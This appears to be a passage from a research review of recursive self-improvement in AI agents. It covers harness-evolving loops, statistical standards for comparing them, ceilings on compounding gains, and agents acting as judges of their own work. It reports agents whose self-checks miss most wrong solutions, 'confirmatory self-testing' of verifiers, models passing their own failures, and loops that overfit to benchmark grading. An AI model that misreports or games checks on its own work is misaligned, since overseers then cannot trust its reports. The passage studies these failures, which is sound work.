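Each proposal can contain only a limited number of separate edits. On coding tasks, the limit falls from four to one over 20 rounds, which makes it easier to tell which edit caused a later gain. Before any test, a critic model reads the changed code and rejects task names, answers and other details specific to the benchmark.

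Xia and colleagues also measured noise by running the unchanged harness repeatedly, and found that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 could differ by three passes in 178 attempts. The loop therefore accepts an edit that gains three passes or fewer only if it also saves tokens or adds a new kind of component. An edit with a larger gain may use 10% more tokens than the old version, plus another 25% for each additional pass. In the first round, two proposals added an instruction for the agent to check its work before finishing. The loop accepted the one that gained 3.9 points and rejected the other, which gained 1.7 points but used 26% more tokens.

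Finally, when changes to a component have brought no gain for several rounds, the loop gives the improver that component as a candidate for deletion. The loop can therefore remove useless rules that other acceptance tests would keep.

In one experiment, the loop developed a harness on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. Xia and colleagues then tested the harness on 40 held-out tasks from that benchmark and on three other benchmarks of professional work.

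| Harness | Tasks used in the search | Held-out tasks, same benchmark | Average of three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Loop without the restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The unrestricted loop gained most on its own tasks and almost nothing on the other benchmarks. The two loops nearly tied on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, so without the other benchmarks, researchers would have missed the difference.

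The finished harnesses help explain it. An earlier method, Meta-Harness, had added 730 words of instructions that restated how Harvey LAB grades its tasks. Another, TTHE, had added about 8,500 words, about 1,000 of which applied only to documents with tracked changes. RRSI accepted four of the 32 proposals it tested. Those four made the agent recheck its finished file, for instance for figures it had left out.

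Gemini 3.5 Flash had the largest gain on tasks used in the search, rising 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 64.6% to 78.7%. Its harness added only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains on five benchmarks not used in the search ranged from 1.8 to 4.7 points. When Xia and colleagues repeated each of these searches with Opus, the average on the three professional benchmarks was 43.7, almost the same as before.

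Some of the improvement may come from extra computation, since the RRSI harness uses 55% more tokens than the original. The study also doesn't show which restriction matters most, because it removes them only in groups. The critic may have contributed little directly. In the coding run, it rejected only one of 38 proposals, and did so because the edit changed a different component from the one it named.

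### Scoring edits before they run

If a loop could recognize promising edits in advance, it could test fewer of them, and fewer would score well by luck. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, from October 2026, tries this. Each search begins by making 96 edits and measuring the results on 16 tasks. It then fits a linear formula that predicts an edited agent's success rate from its parent's success rate and eight numbers that summarize the text of the edit. From then on, the agent proposes eight edits at a time, and the loop runs only the one with the highest prediction.

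The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured results, with a rank correlation between 0.18 and 0.34, where 0 would be useless and 1 perfect. But weak predictions can still be useful when the alternative is to ignore what the edits contain.

One of the two benchmarks was HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems. Sixteen of them were used to fit the formula. Results on another 48, the steering tasks, determined which agents became parents and which one won. The final score came from the remaining 100, the held-out tasks, so a lucky result on the steering tasks could make the wrong agent win but couldn't inflate its final score.

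With GPT-4o, the winners averaged 87.0% on the held-out tasks over twelve searches. With a version of the formula that used only the parent's success rate, they averaged 84.2%. If each method had run once, this gap would mean little, because the standard error of the difference between two such scores on 100 tasks is about 5 points. Over twelve paired searches, the average difference was 2.83 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 5.01. If the two methods were equally good, a lead this large would occur about 1% of the time. So the difference exceeds the noise between searches, but the interval doesn't show how much it would change with a different set of problems.

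The formula's lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection rule is less certain. It was 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 4.7, so it could be chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the formula's lead over the parent-only version on HumanEval+ could also be chance. On Polyglot, the formula beat the parent-only version by about 5 points with both models, more than 2.5 standard errors in each case. Considering the text of the edit therefore probably helps, but it may not beat the best existing way of choosing parents.

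### What a trustworthy comparison needs

One requirement is enough runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a standard approximation for the number of runs each version needs:

runs ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

Scores in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Small studies often rank agents in the wrong order. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared averages of three runs, the weaker combination of agent and model came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led by 0.054 after a single run, partly because it led by 0.300 on one task. Three more runs of each configuration did not support the lead.

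The final test also needs fresh tasks. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. IQuestLab's *ModularRSI* goes further by running its whole search on 2,000 tasks separate from the benchmarks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 47.57% to 52.43%, which is only about four more tasks out of 89. If a developer sees the final score, changes the loop and tries again, those tasks are no longer fresh because they have begun to influence the selection.

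Each alternative should get the same computing budget, including what the search itself uses. The searches on HumanEval+ met this condition because each method used 8,496 test runs. The formula used most of its runs on the 96 initial edits and then tested only 24 more, while the Huxley-Gödel method tested 176. A loop should also be compared with simpler uses of the same computing, such as more attempts at each task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and found that evolving the harness did no better. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar games, evolving the harness beat the simpler search by 80%.

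A report should state how many variants the search tried, including those it discarded. An agent with a true success rate of 50% will solve at least 32 of 50 tasks about 3% of the time. Among 20 such agents, at least one will do so about half the time.

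## Whether one improvement makes the next one easier

An agent that scores higher on new tasks over enough runs is better at those tasks, but it may be no better at improving agents. Recursive self-improvement requires both, so the ability to improve agents needs a separate test.

The test compares an old and a new version of the system as improvers. Each gets the same third system to work on and the same budget. Let G(I, A, k) be the gain on held-out tasks when improver I starts from agent A and makes k attempts. The new version passes if, by more than chance would explain,

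G(new, A, k) > G(old, A, k)

Having both versions edit a third system gives them the same starting point. If each version edited itself, the new one would have fewer obvious faults left to fix, and its next edit might improve it less even if it were the better editor. The budgets must match because a version with twice the budget for each edit may find more improvements without being better at looking for them.

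A score can keep rising even if one improvement doesn't make the next one easier. Suppose an improver never changes, and one in five of its edits adds two points. After 50 edits, the score will have risen by about 20 points. A score can also level off while the improver is getting better, because easy improvements tend to come first and the remaining problems may be harder.

Averages over several runs can also mislead. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes experiments that retrain a small model on problems it wrote. In one experiment, the combined results improved at each of three steps, but each step's gain came from a single run, so the combined results don't show that any one run improved twice.

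### The argument that gains compound

The argument for expecting recursive self-improvement from coding agents is that editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. Each improvement would then make the next one easier, and the gains would compound.

The opening premise is mostly right, since a harness consists of code and text. But besides writing the edit, something has to work out why the agent failed and decide what to change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a separate model made that decision, following a procedure that the agents couldn't edit.

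An agent that gets better at coding may not get better at editing itself. On a coding benchmark, the agent gets a description of the bug, and a test shows whether the repair works. An agent that edits its own harness has no such description, and the effect of an edit may become clear only after dozens of runs. Still, some evidence suggests that coding skill does carry over to self-editing. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) made less progress when its original agent wrote every edit than when the improved agents wrote them.

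Even if better coders are better editors, gains compound only if the improver gets better faster than the remaining improvements get harder. Suppose each accepted edit makes the improver 10% more productive but also uses up easy fixes, which cuts the next gain by 20%. Each gain is then 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times the previous one. This improver would pass the test for recursion after every edit, but its gains would shrink, and their total would never exceed about 8.3 times the first gain. If using up easy fixes cut the next gain by only 5%, each gain would be 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 times the previous one, and the gains would grow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same two effects for a whole research system, including people, and adds the delay before an improvement makes research more productive.

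### Whether high scorers have better descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, examined the premise that better coders are better at improving themselves. DGM and SICA favor agents with high benchmark scores when choosing which to develop further. If the premise holds, those agents should also have the most successful descendants.

To check this, Wang and colleagues rate an agent by its clade, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley. An agent's clade is the agent itself together with all its descendants. The clade's value is the score that its best member can be expected to reach by the end of the search:

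CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′), over all a′ in the clade of a ]

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity, and U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves. The expected value E is an average over the ways the search might continue.

A Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only after proving that it helps. Wang and colleagues prove that a program that knew every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions about which rewrites to accept. Their proof assumes that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, every edit takes the same resources, and searching for proofs takes none.

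No program knows the true CMP, because it depends on edits that don't exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it from the results so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks passed in the clade / tasks attempted in the clade

Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks, and its two children have solved 4 and 5 of 10. Agent B has solved only 4 of 10, but its children have solved 7 and 8. A rule based only on an agent's own score would choose A. HGM would be more likely to choose B, because its clade estimate pools an agent's results with those of its descendants, giving 15/30 (50%) for A and 19/30 (63%) for B. This estimate is an average, whereas the true value depends on the clade's best member. HGM reduces the difference by running more tests on the agents that are doing well, which gives them more weight in the average.

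After the searches finished, Wang and colleagues checked how well each method's own measure would have predicted the score of each agent's best descendant. They left the branch containing that descendant out of HGM's estimate, so that the estimate wouldn't include the result it was meant to predict. The correlations below give more weight to estimates based on more test results.

| Measure used to choose parents | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
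|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| DGM | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.63 |

A correlation of 0.44 means the measure accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the descendants' best scores, while a correlation of 0.27 means it accounts for less than a tenth. HGM's lead on SWE-bench Verified is less secure than it looks in the table, because without the weighting HGM's correlation falls to 0.51, compared with 0.44 for SICA.

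The weak correlations are evidence against the premise, but they don't refute it. A score on 60 tasks is imprecise, and imprecision lowers any correlation. The success of an agent's descendants also depends on more than its skill as an editor. Children inherit most of their parent's code, so a good parent tends to have good children even if it edits badly, and an agent with many descendants has more chances to produce an outstanding one.

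The clade estimate seems to help the search. With 800 task runs for each method, HGM raised the score on the 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 40.0% to 56.7%. DGM reached 53.3%, two tasks fewer, and used more than twice as much processor time. In a longer search, HGM raised the score on all 500 tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also solved 40.1% of 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, compared with 34.8% for the original agent. These are gains in coding, but the experiment did not give an early and a late agent the same system to improve.

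### Hyperagents: an improver that can edit itself

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also led the work on DGM, makes that comparison. The new system lets agents edit the procedure for deciding what to change, which DGM kept fixed. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent and an improver, and the improver can rewrite any part of the program, including itself.

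The starting hyperagent was deliberately simple. Its task agent called a language model once per task and returned the answer. Its improver received the location of the code, the earlier test results, the number of iterations left and an instruction to modify whatever it chose. As in DGM, the system kept the variants in an archive and used a fixed rule to choose the parents of new ones.

Zhang and colleagues chose four kinds of work. In coding, the new system gained about as much on Polyglot as DGM had. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the formula that rewards a simulated four-legged robot during training. Agents practiced on making the robot walk forward, and the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible, which requires a different formula. Zhang and colleagues set aside the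 fourth kind, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, to test the improvers later.

The table gives median scores on held-out tasks over five runs of 100 iterations.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents, improver fixed | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents, improver editable | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| DGM, adapted to each domain by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |

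The system made much more progress when it could edit the part of itself that makes improvements. It also did at least as well as a version of DGM that people had adapted to each domain, though its lead was small enough to be due to chance. In paper review, the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the later gain came from learning how to submit an answer.

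Zhang and colleagues define imp@k, or "improvement at k", to measure improvers. An improver produces up to k new task agents from a starting one and is not allowed to change itself. The new agent that scores best on validation tasks is then run on separate test tasks, and imp@k is its test score minus the starting agent's. The test for recursion is to compare the imp@k of an old and a new improver that start from the same task agent.

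Hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot reward design were given 50 iterations on mathematics grading, a domain they had never seen. The two halves of each hyperagent were also moved separately.

| What came from the earlier runs | imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Improver only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
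| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

With the same starting task agent and the same number of iterations, the developed improver gained 0.62 and the original gained nothing. This is clear evidence that earlier improvements made later ones easier. Improvers from the hand-adapted DGM runs also gained nothing on mathematics grading, so practice at improving agents was not enough by itself.

The logs suggest that the new improvers had learned to make better use of past results. One had written a program that recorded every generation's scores and calculated whether they were rising. It also kept notes on causes. In one note, it wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was slightly less accurate but better balanced, and it proposed combining the two. It later noted that an attempted correction had gone too far, because the agent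 now accepted 94% of papers, and planned to make the reviewing criteria stricter. The original improver could also see past results, but it had no such system for learning from them.

The size of the difference probably exaggerates how much better the new improvers are. The starting grader scored zero because it also used the wrong format. An improver that fixes the format can gain a lot at once, while one that misses the problem stays at zero however good its other edits are. Progress was much slower when Zhang and colleagues started from ProofAutoGrader, a working grader that people had designed for this task. Over 200 iterations, its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The budget also counted iterations rather than computation, so an improver that did more work in each iteration may have had an advantage.

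The head start also didn't clearly last. In another experiment, the improvers could edit themselves for 200 iterations on mathematics grading. Those that began with the earlier experience reached 0.64 and those that began from nothing reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiments show an improver going from poor to competent and taking that competence to a new domain, but not a competent improver producing a still better one, and so on.

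People also kept control of the model's weights, the set of tasks and the evaluation method, which all stayed fixed. The rule for choosing parents stayed fixed too, except in a preliminary experiment. Zhang and colleagues state that their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

Two later studies report smaller advantages in similar comparisons. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), the improver added 7.2 points after the system had updated it, compared with 4.9 without the update. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) tested whether an improver benefits from a record of its earlier work. In each of ten pairs of coding runs, two improvers continued from the same harness, but only one had the record. The improver with the record did better in nine pairs, and its average advantage across all ten was 2.36 points.

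The second study also shows why experience may be more useful to keep than a finished harness. On one set of tasks, Gemini scored 68.4 with a harness that had evolved with Claude Opus, but 73.9 with the simple harness from which the search had begun.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco that uses two nested loops to improve an agent that does AI research. In the inner loop, the research agent works on problems such as training a model or improving another agent's harness, with a fixed amount of money for each. It sees only a public score, but its grade comes from a private score on hidden data. In the outer loop, an improver rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far.

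In an eight-day run, the improver produced 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The accepted changes affected how the agent searches and what it remembers. The original agent always built on its best solution so far. The final one, AIDE-85, switches between five strategies and regularly reworks its best solution using a different strategy. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks.

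On four benchmarks outside the search, including one on weather forecasting, AIDE-85 matched or beat the engineers' agent, so the gains don't come only from selection on the original tasks. But an earlier version, AIDE-47, beat AIDE-85 on two of the four, and Srikanth and colleagues can't say which of the accepted changes matter. One of those changes, a rule meant to avoid solutions that had scored well by luck, never affected which solution the agent chose on the outside benchmarks.

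The engineers' agent made all seven improvements and stayed the same throughout the run. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the engineers' agent edits next. Since the agent making the edits didn't change, the rising score can't show that improvement became easier.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate experiment, which they call the ignition test, to compare AIDE-47 with the engineers' agent as improvers. Each was the improver in three new runs. All six runs started with AIDE-47 as the agent to improve and lasted 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 with AIDE-47 as improver and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The runs with AIDE-47 as improver got close to their final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but with three runs on each side, that difference could easily be chance. The researchers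 call the result inconclusive.

The draw is still informative, because an agent developed by a program did about as well in this role as one that people had worked on for two years. It does not show whether AIDE-47 had become a better improver than its ancestor, the original research agent, because no run tested that agent as an improver. Both averages also ended near the original search's 0.778. If the tasks leave little room above that level, the experiment could have missed a real difference between the two improvers. More runs might settle the matter, but Srikanth and colleagues consider them too expensive.

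AI may also be speeding up research at whole companies. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Such acceleration doesn't require agents to edit their own configurations, and an agent that passed the test for recursion might still do little to speed up a company's research overall. A doubled pace also doesn't show that the acceleration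 will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

### The case for a ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that repeated revision must run into diminishing returns as long as the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed. If quality starts at V₀ and the best reachable result is B, then all later gains together can't exceed the difference:

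gain 1 + gain 2 + gain 3 + … ≤ B − V₀

An agent that starts with a score of 0.6 out of a possible 1.0 can gain at most 0.4, however many rounds it runs, so its gains per round must eventually shrink toward zero.

An agent can raise the limit on its own improvement by building tools that let it do more. For example, it might write a script that runs each test in isolation and keep it for later. It could then check repairs that it couldn't check before, even though its weights are the same. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that the weights still set a final limit. If so, an agent with a fixed model must eventually stop improving, but its progress won't necessarily slow steadily before then.

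The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't settle the important questions of how high the ceiling is and how soon an agent will get near it. It also applies to any score with a maximum. Even an improver that got better every day would show shrinking gains as it approached 100% on a benchmark, so a flattening curve alone is poor evidence against recursive improvement.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their data add little evidence on whether one improvement makes the next one easier. They had two Claude models revise their own repairs to 55 coding tasks over four rounds. The stronger model's average gain per round fell from 15.6 points to 6.8 and then 2.9. But the loop stopped working on a task once it was solved, so later rounds had fewer and harder tasks. They also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, where the amount of code changed usually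 fell from one commit to the next. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions by programmers working before AI tools existed, so it may be typical of editing with or without AI.

They propose an experiment that could separate these explanations, but haven't run it. It would test one fixed model with four harnesses: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. Every version would complete every round on the same tasks. Researchers would record the gain per round and how many tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If the argument is right, agents with each of the three fixed sets of tools should stop improving at some level, which would be higher with more useful tools. Only the agent that writes its own tools could raise that level during a run.

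In longer loops, most of the gain usually comes early. *CoEvoBench* (2026) has language models improve an agent by revising its harness and retraining its model. In most runs, the first candidate captured most of the gain. In the longest run, which had 16 candidates, only two candidates in the long final stretch improved on the best result, and both combined a revised harness with retraining. This is consistent with the model's weights having become the limit, but it is a single run. In *RSI-Forge* (2026), agents worked on 120 research problems over three sessions. The three stronger models made most of their progress in the first session, but on 84% of the problems at least one model improved again later.

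Some of the early gains are also specific to the tasks used for development. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) had models build and revise complete harnesses for the games in ARC-AGI-3 in 27 separate lines of development. The revisions improved performance on the practice games by 5.6 points more than on held-out games, where they didn't consistently help.

The system in *The Trinity* (2026) gained the most in its first iteration, but the next three together added another 6.4 points on benchmarks it had not trained on. It keeps producing new practice material and collecting new records of its agents' work. This may matter because *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that models refining themselves without new information typically stopped improving after two or three rounds.

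A loop can also stall if its tests stay the same. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows once an agent has learned everything a fixed test suite can measure. The selection rule cannot distinguish between two variants that pass every test, even if one would do much better on harder work.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which covers 1,250 papers, distinguishes bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. It calls the bounded kind an engineering success, as long as the loop gets reliable outside signals. It finds the open-ended kind limited in theory and in experiments, and also in practice, because nobody has a dependable way to verify judgments about what to work on and what counts as better. It concludes that "self-improvement is only as real as its verification." The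 survey dates from July 2026, before the positive results in MetaRSI and the study of improvement records, but the loops behind those results also relied on benchmarks to decide what counted as better.

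## The agent as judge of its own work

Most everyday work, such as fixing a bug or adding a page, doesn't come with hidden tests like those in a benchmark, so something else has to decide whether the result is good. The agent that did the work is the easiest choice, because it already has the task in context and can give a verdict in seconds. A self-modifying loop that accepts this verdict can run on almost any task. But whenever the agent rates bad work as good, the loop may keep the instructions that produced it.

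### Five degrees of self-judgment

Take again the online shop that sometimes charges customers twice, and suppose a single agent has tried to fix the bug. These graders could judge the fix, in rough order of independence:

| Grader | What this step removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The same session | Nothing | The agent's reasoning, including any mistake in it, is still in context |
| A fresh copy of the agent | The earlier conversation | The same weights and usually the same instructions |
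| A different model | The shared weights | Similar training data, and a verdict based only on reading the code |
| A program that runs tests the agent wrote | Guesswork about what the code does in those tests | The agent's choice of what to test |
| A program that runs tests the agent did not write | That choice | Gaps and errors in the tests |

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a bug that charges some customers twice. It believes that impatient customers are clicking twice, so it disables the button after the first click. The real cause is that the shop resends a payment request when the payment company responds slowly. If the agent reviews its fix in the same session, it still believes its own explanation. A fresh copy hasn't seen that explanation but may reach it again from the same bug report. If the agent writes a test, the test clicks the button twice, finds one charge and passes. The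 test correctly shows that a double click produces only one charge, but it doesn't check what happens when the payment company responds slowly. A test based on the records of the affected orders would show that the bug is still there.

The order isn't strict. A different model that only reads the code might notice the problem with slow responses, which the agent's own test would miss. A developer can also combine the steps by having a different model write the tests.

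### Why a judge may miss the same errors

The main argument against self-judgment is that the judge shares the worker's blind spots. An agent usually fixes the errors it finds, so the errors left in its finished work are mostly ones it missed. A judge with the same weights will probably miss many of them too.

How much this matters depends on how much the judge's errors overlap with the worker's. If a worker gets 20% of its tasks wrong and the judge misses one in five of those wrong solutions, regardless of the type of error, the judge accepts bad work on 4% of all tasks. If the judge misses exactly the errors that the worker makes, it accepts bad work on the full 20%.

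### How well agents check their own code

In 2023, self-correction methods such as Self-Refine and Reflexion had a model criticize its own answer and try again. By 2024, CRITIC and Self-Debugging had added evidence from tools or from running code. *Mind the Gap* found that self-correction soon stalls without such evidence. Today's coding agents run code constantly, so they have plenty of evidence, but they don't always interpret it correctly.

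In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each run, they found the moment when the agent first had a complete solution, recreated the environment as it was then, and ran the official grader. They then compared the grader's result with that of the agent's own checks.

The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of runs. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks caught only 61% of wrong solutions, and when they reported no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time.

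A pass is weak evidence that a solution is right, partly because most first solutions were wrong. If 31 of 100 solutions are right, roughly the share these averages imply, the agents would pass about 28 of them and 27 of the 69 wrong ones, so only about half of the passes would be correct. If 80 of the 100 were right, the same checks would pass 72 right solutions and 8 wrong ones, so 90% of the passes would be correct. With the same checking skill, an agent's passes are therefore more reliable on easy tasks than on hard ones.

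The checks were still useful. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one, even though the agents fixed only about half of the errors they correctly detected.

Studies of finished work are less encouraging. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build features in stages, work met the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's last self-written test had passed, and 47.9% of the time when it had failed. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models to accept or reject finished code without knowing who had written it. The models, which included GPT-6 Astra, were right 53% of the time.

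These results are consistent with the gains that Luo and colleagues found. Before finishing, agents fix many of the errors they detect, so the remaining errors are disproportionately ones their checks can't detect. Self-checks can therefore help agents improve their work even if they are nearly useless for grading the final result.

Undetected errors also affect later work. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents sequences of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the sequences. Much of that drop comes from the length of the sequences, since an agent with a 95% chance on each of 20 independent requests would get them all right only 36% of the time. More importantly, the next request failed about twice as often after an undetected error.

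They then tested how much an outside verdict helps. After each failed request, the agent was told that verification had failed and got one chance to repair its work. The share of completed sequences rose from 51% to 59%. Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their errors when told only that something was wrong, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed. Some repairs also broke tests that had previously passed, and the share of sequences where this happened rose by 3 to 9 points.

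### When the agent writes the tests

A loop can have the agent write tests and a program run them. *HarnessPro* (2026), for example, uses tests written by a language model to compare edits to a harness. The result then comes from running the tests instead of from the agent's opinion, but the agent still chooses what to test.

*VerifierBench* (2026) shows how that choice can go wrong. Agents wrote verifiers, programs that decide whether a solution is acceptable, and then tested them on sample solutions. In a group of 16 verifiers with unjustified requirements, the agents had tested eight using only solutions that happened to meet those requirements, a practice the study calls "confirmatory self-testing". One verifier, for a Django bug, wrongly restricted which files a fix could change. The agent's sample fix changed a permitted file, so the verifier seemed to work, and more tests of the same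 kind wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

An agent can understand its task correctly and still write incomplete tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a strong agent that worked from precise specifications and whose finished programs passed every hidden test suite. One program used idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and correctly tied each key to a user, but none of the agent's own tests checked this. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the keys to a login session instead, all of the agent's tests still passed, while an independent verifier caught the fault. Such a gap does no harm while the code is correct, but the agent's tests won't catch a later edit that introduces the fault.

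*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that some agents working on engineering simulations passed their own checks but then failed an independent evaluation.

### Whether models favor their own work

A judge might also rate its own work more highly than equally good work by others. Researchers call this self-preference, and it is easy to mismeasure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that when a strong model always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker one, its answers may be better.

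Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, dealt with this by using questions that have known answers. In one experiment, 12 models judged whether programs would pass particular tests. Pombal and colleagues looked at the cases where a program actually failed and calculated

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that the judge passes

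Eight of the 12 judges reliably passed a larger share of their own failures than of other models' failures. The share was 1.8 times as large for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 times as large for GPT-5.

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, despite its high ratio. A ratio of 20 means it passed at most 5% of the other models' failures. We also can't tell from the ratio whether GPT-5 favored its own programs or failed to see the same errors it had missed while writing them. Either way, a faulty program gets a passing grade, which harms the loop.

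*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study in medicine, compared how models ranked their own answers with how outside judges ranked them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. The models also favored answers from their own family by about as much, so using a judge from the same family may add little independence.

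A model's bias toward its own work has a less direct effect in a self-modifying loop than in a contest between companies' models. The variants in a loop usually share one model, so the bias needn't favor any particular variant. But it can make all of them look better than they are, and it can reward edits that push the work toward what the model rates highly, which may differ from what the user wants.

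### Two requests that test the case for self-judgment

Self-judgment has advantages. Checking work is often easier than producing it, running code provides evidence from outside the model, and a rubric can replace a vague overall impression with specific questions. These advantages help more with fixing the double-charging bug in a shop that already has a test suite than with making the shop's checkout page pleasant to use.

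A fix for the bug can be much easier to check than to make. The agent may have to trace a payment through several services to find the cause, but it may be able to check the repair by recreating one failed order and counting the charges. It has to choose the right order to recreate, though, and that can require much of the same understanding as the repair. A customer can check the pleasant page at a glance, but the agent has to predict what the customer will think, which may be no easier than designing the page.

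Running the code helps a great deal with the bug. The agent didn't write the existing tests, so they give the shop independent evidence of whether the repair has broken anything they cover. But they evidently didn't catch the double charge. If the agent adds a test for it, the shop has only the agent's own evidence that the bug is gone. On the checkout page, a program can confirm that the buttons work and the page loads quickly, which are necessary for a pleasant page but don't guarantee one.

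A rubric for the bug might include the question, "If the payment company takes 30 seconds to respond, does the customer pay only once?" Running a test is a better way to answer this than having a model read the code. For the page, a rubric could include whether the total price is always visible and whether a customer can correct an address without starting again. These questions make the judgment more consistent and easier to dispute. If the agent writes them, however, they reflect its own idea of what is pleasant.

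The evidence on rubrics is mixed. Pombal and colleagues found that judges using yes-or-no rubrics showed much less self-preference than judges choosing between two answers, but about as much as judges giving each answer a score. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias further but didn't eliminate it. In the medical study, removing the rubric didn't weaken self-preference, which suggests the rubric neither caused nor controlled the bias.

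These two requests also help with a disagreement over whether evaluation is always a coding task. The Hyperagents paper treats evaluation in coding domains as a coding task, and so expects a better coder to evaluate better too. The objection is that evaluation belongs to the person who wants the result, so a loop that runs without that person lacks the standard it is supposed to meet. One reply is that code can measure even subjective things, much as an opinion poll turns approval into a number. But a poll still depends on people's answers, which code can collect and count but can't supply.

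Once someone has decided which payments must work, code can do nearly all of the evaluation for the bug. For the page, it is better to have the agent build several versions, use programs to discard the broken ones, and let the customer choose from the rest. Choosing may take the customer less than a minute, and it provides the information the agent lacks.

### Harness²: comparing behavior without an answer key

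In *Harness²* (October 2026), Xu, Chen and colleagues at Google and Northwestern University tried to improve a harness without giving the loop the correct answers to its tasks, which included coding, office and legal work. Like ELITE, the method uses no task scores during its loop, but it does run the agent on the task before and after each edit and compares what the agent did.

For each new task, the basic method works as follows:

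1. The agent attempts the task with a standard harness. This run serves as the reference.
2. An improver, normally Claude Opus 4.8, reads the log and the result and writes two altered harnesses. One changes how the agent works in general, for instance how it plans or uses tools. The other adds knowledge or procedures for the particular field.
3. The agent attempts the same task with each altered harness, using the same model and environment.
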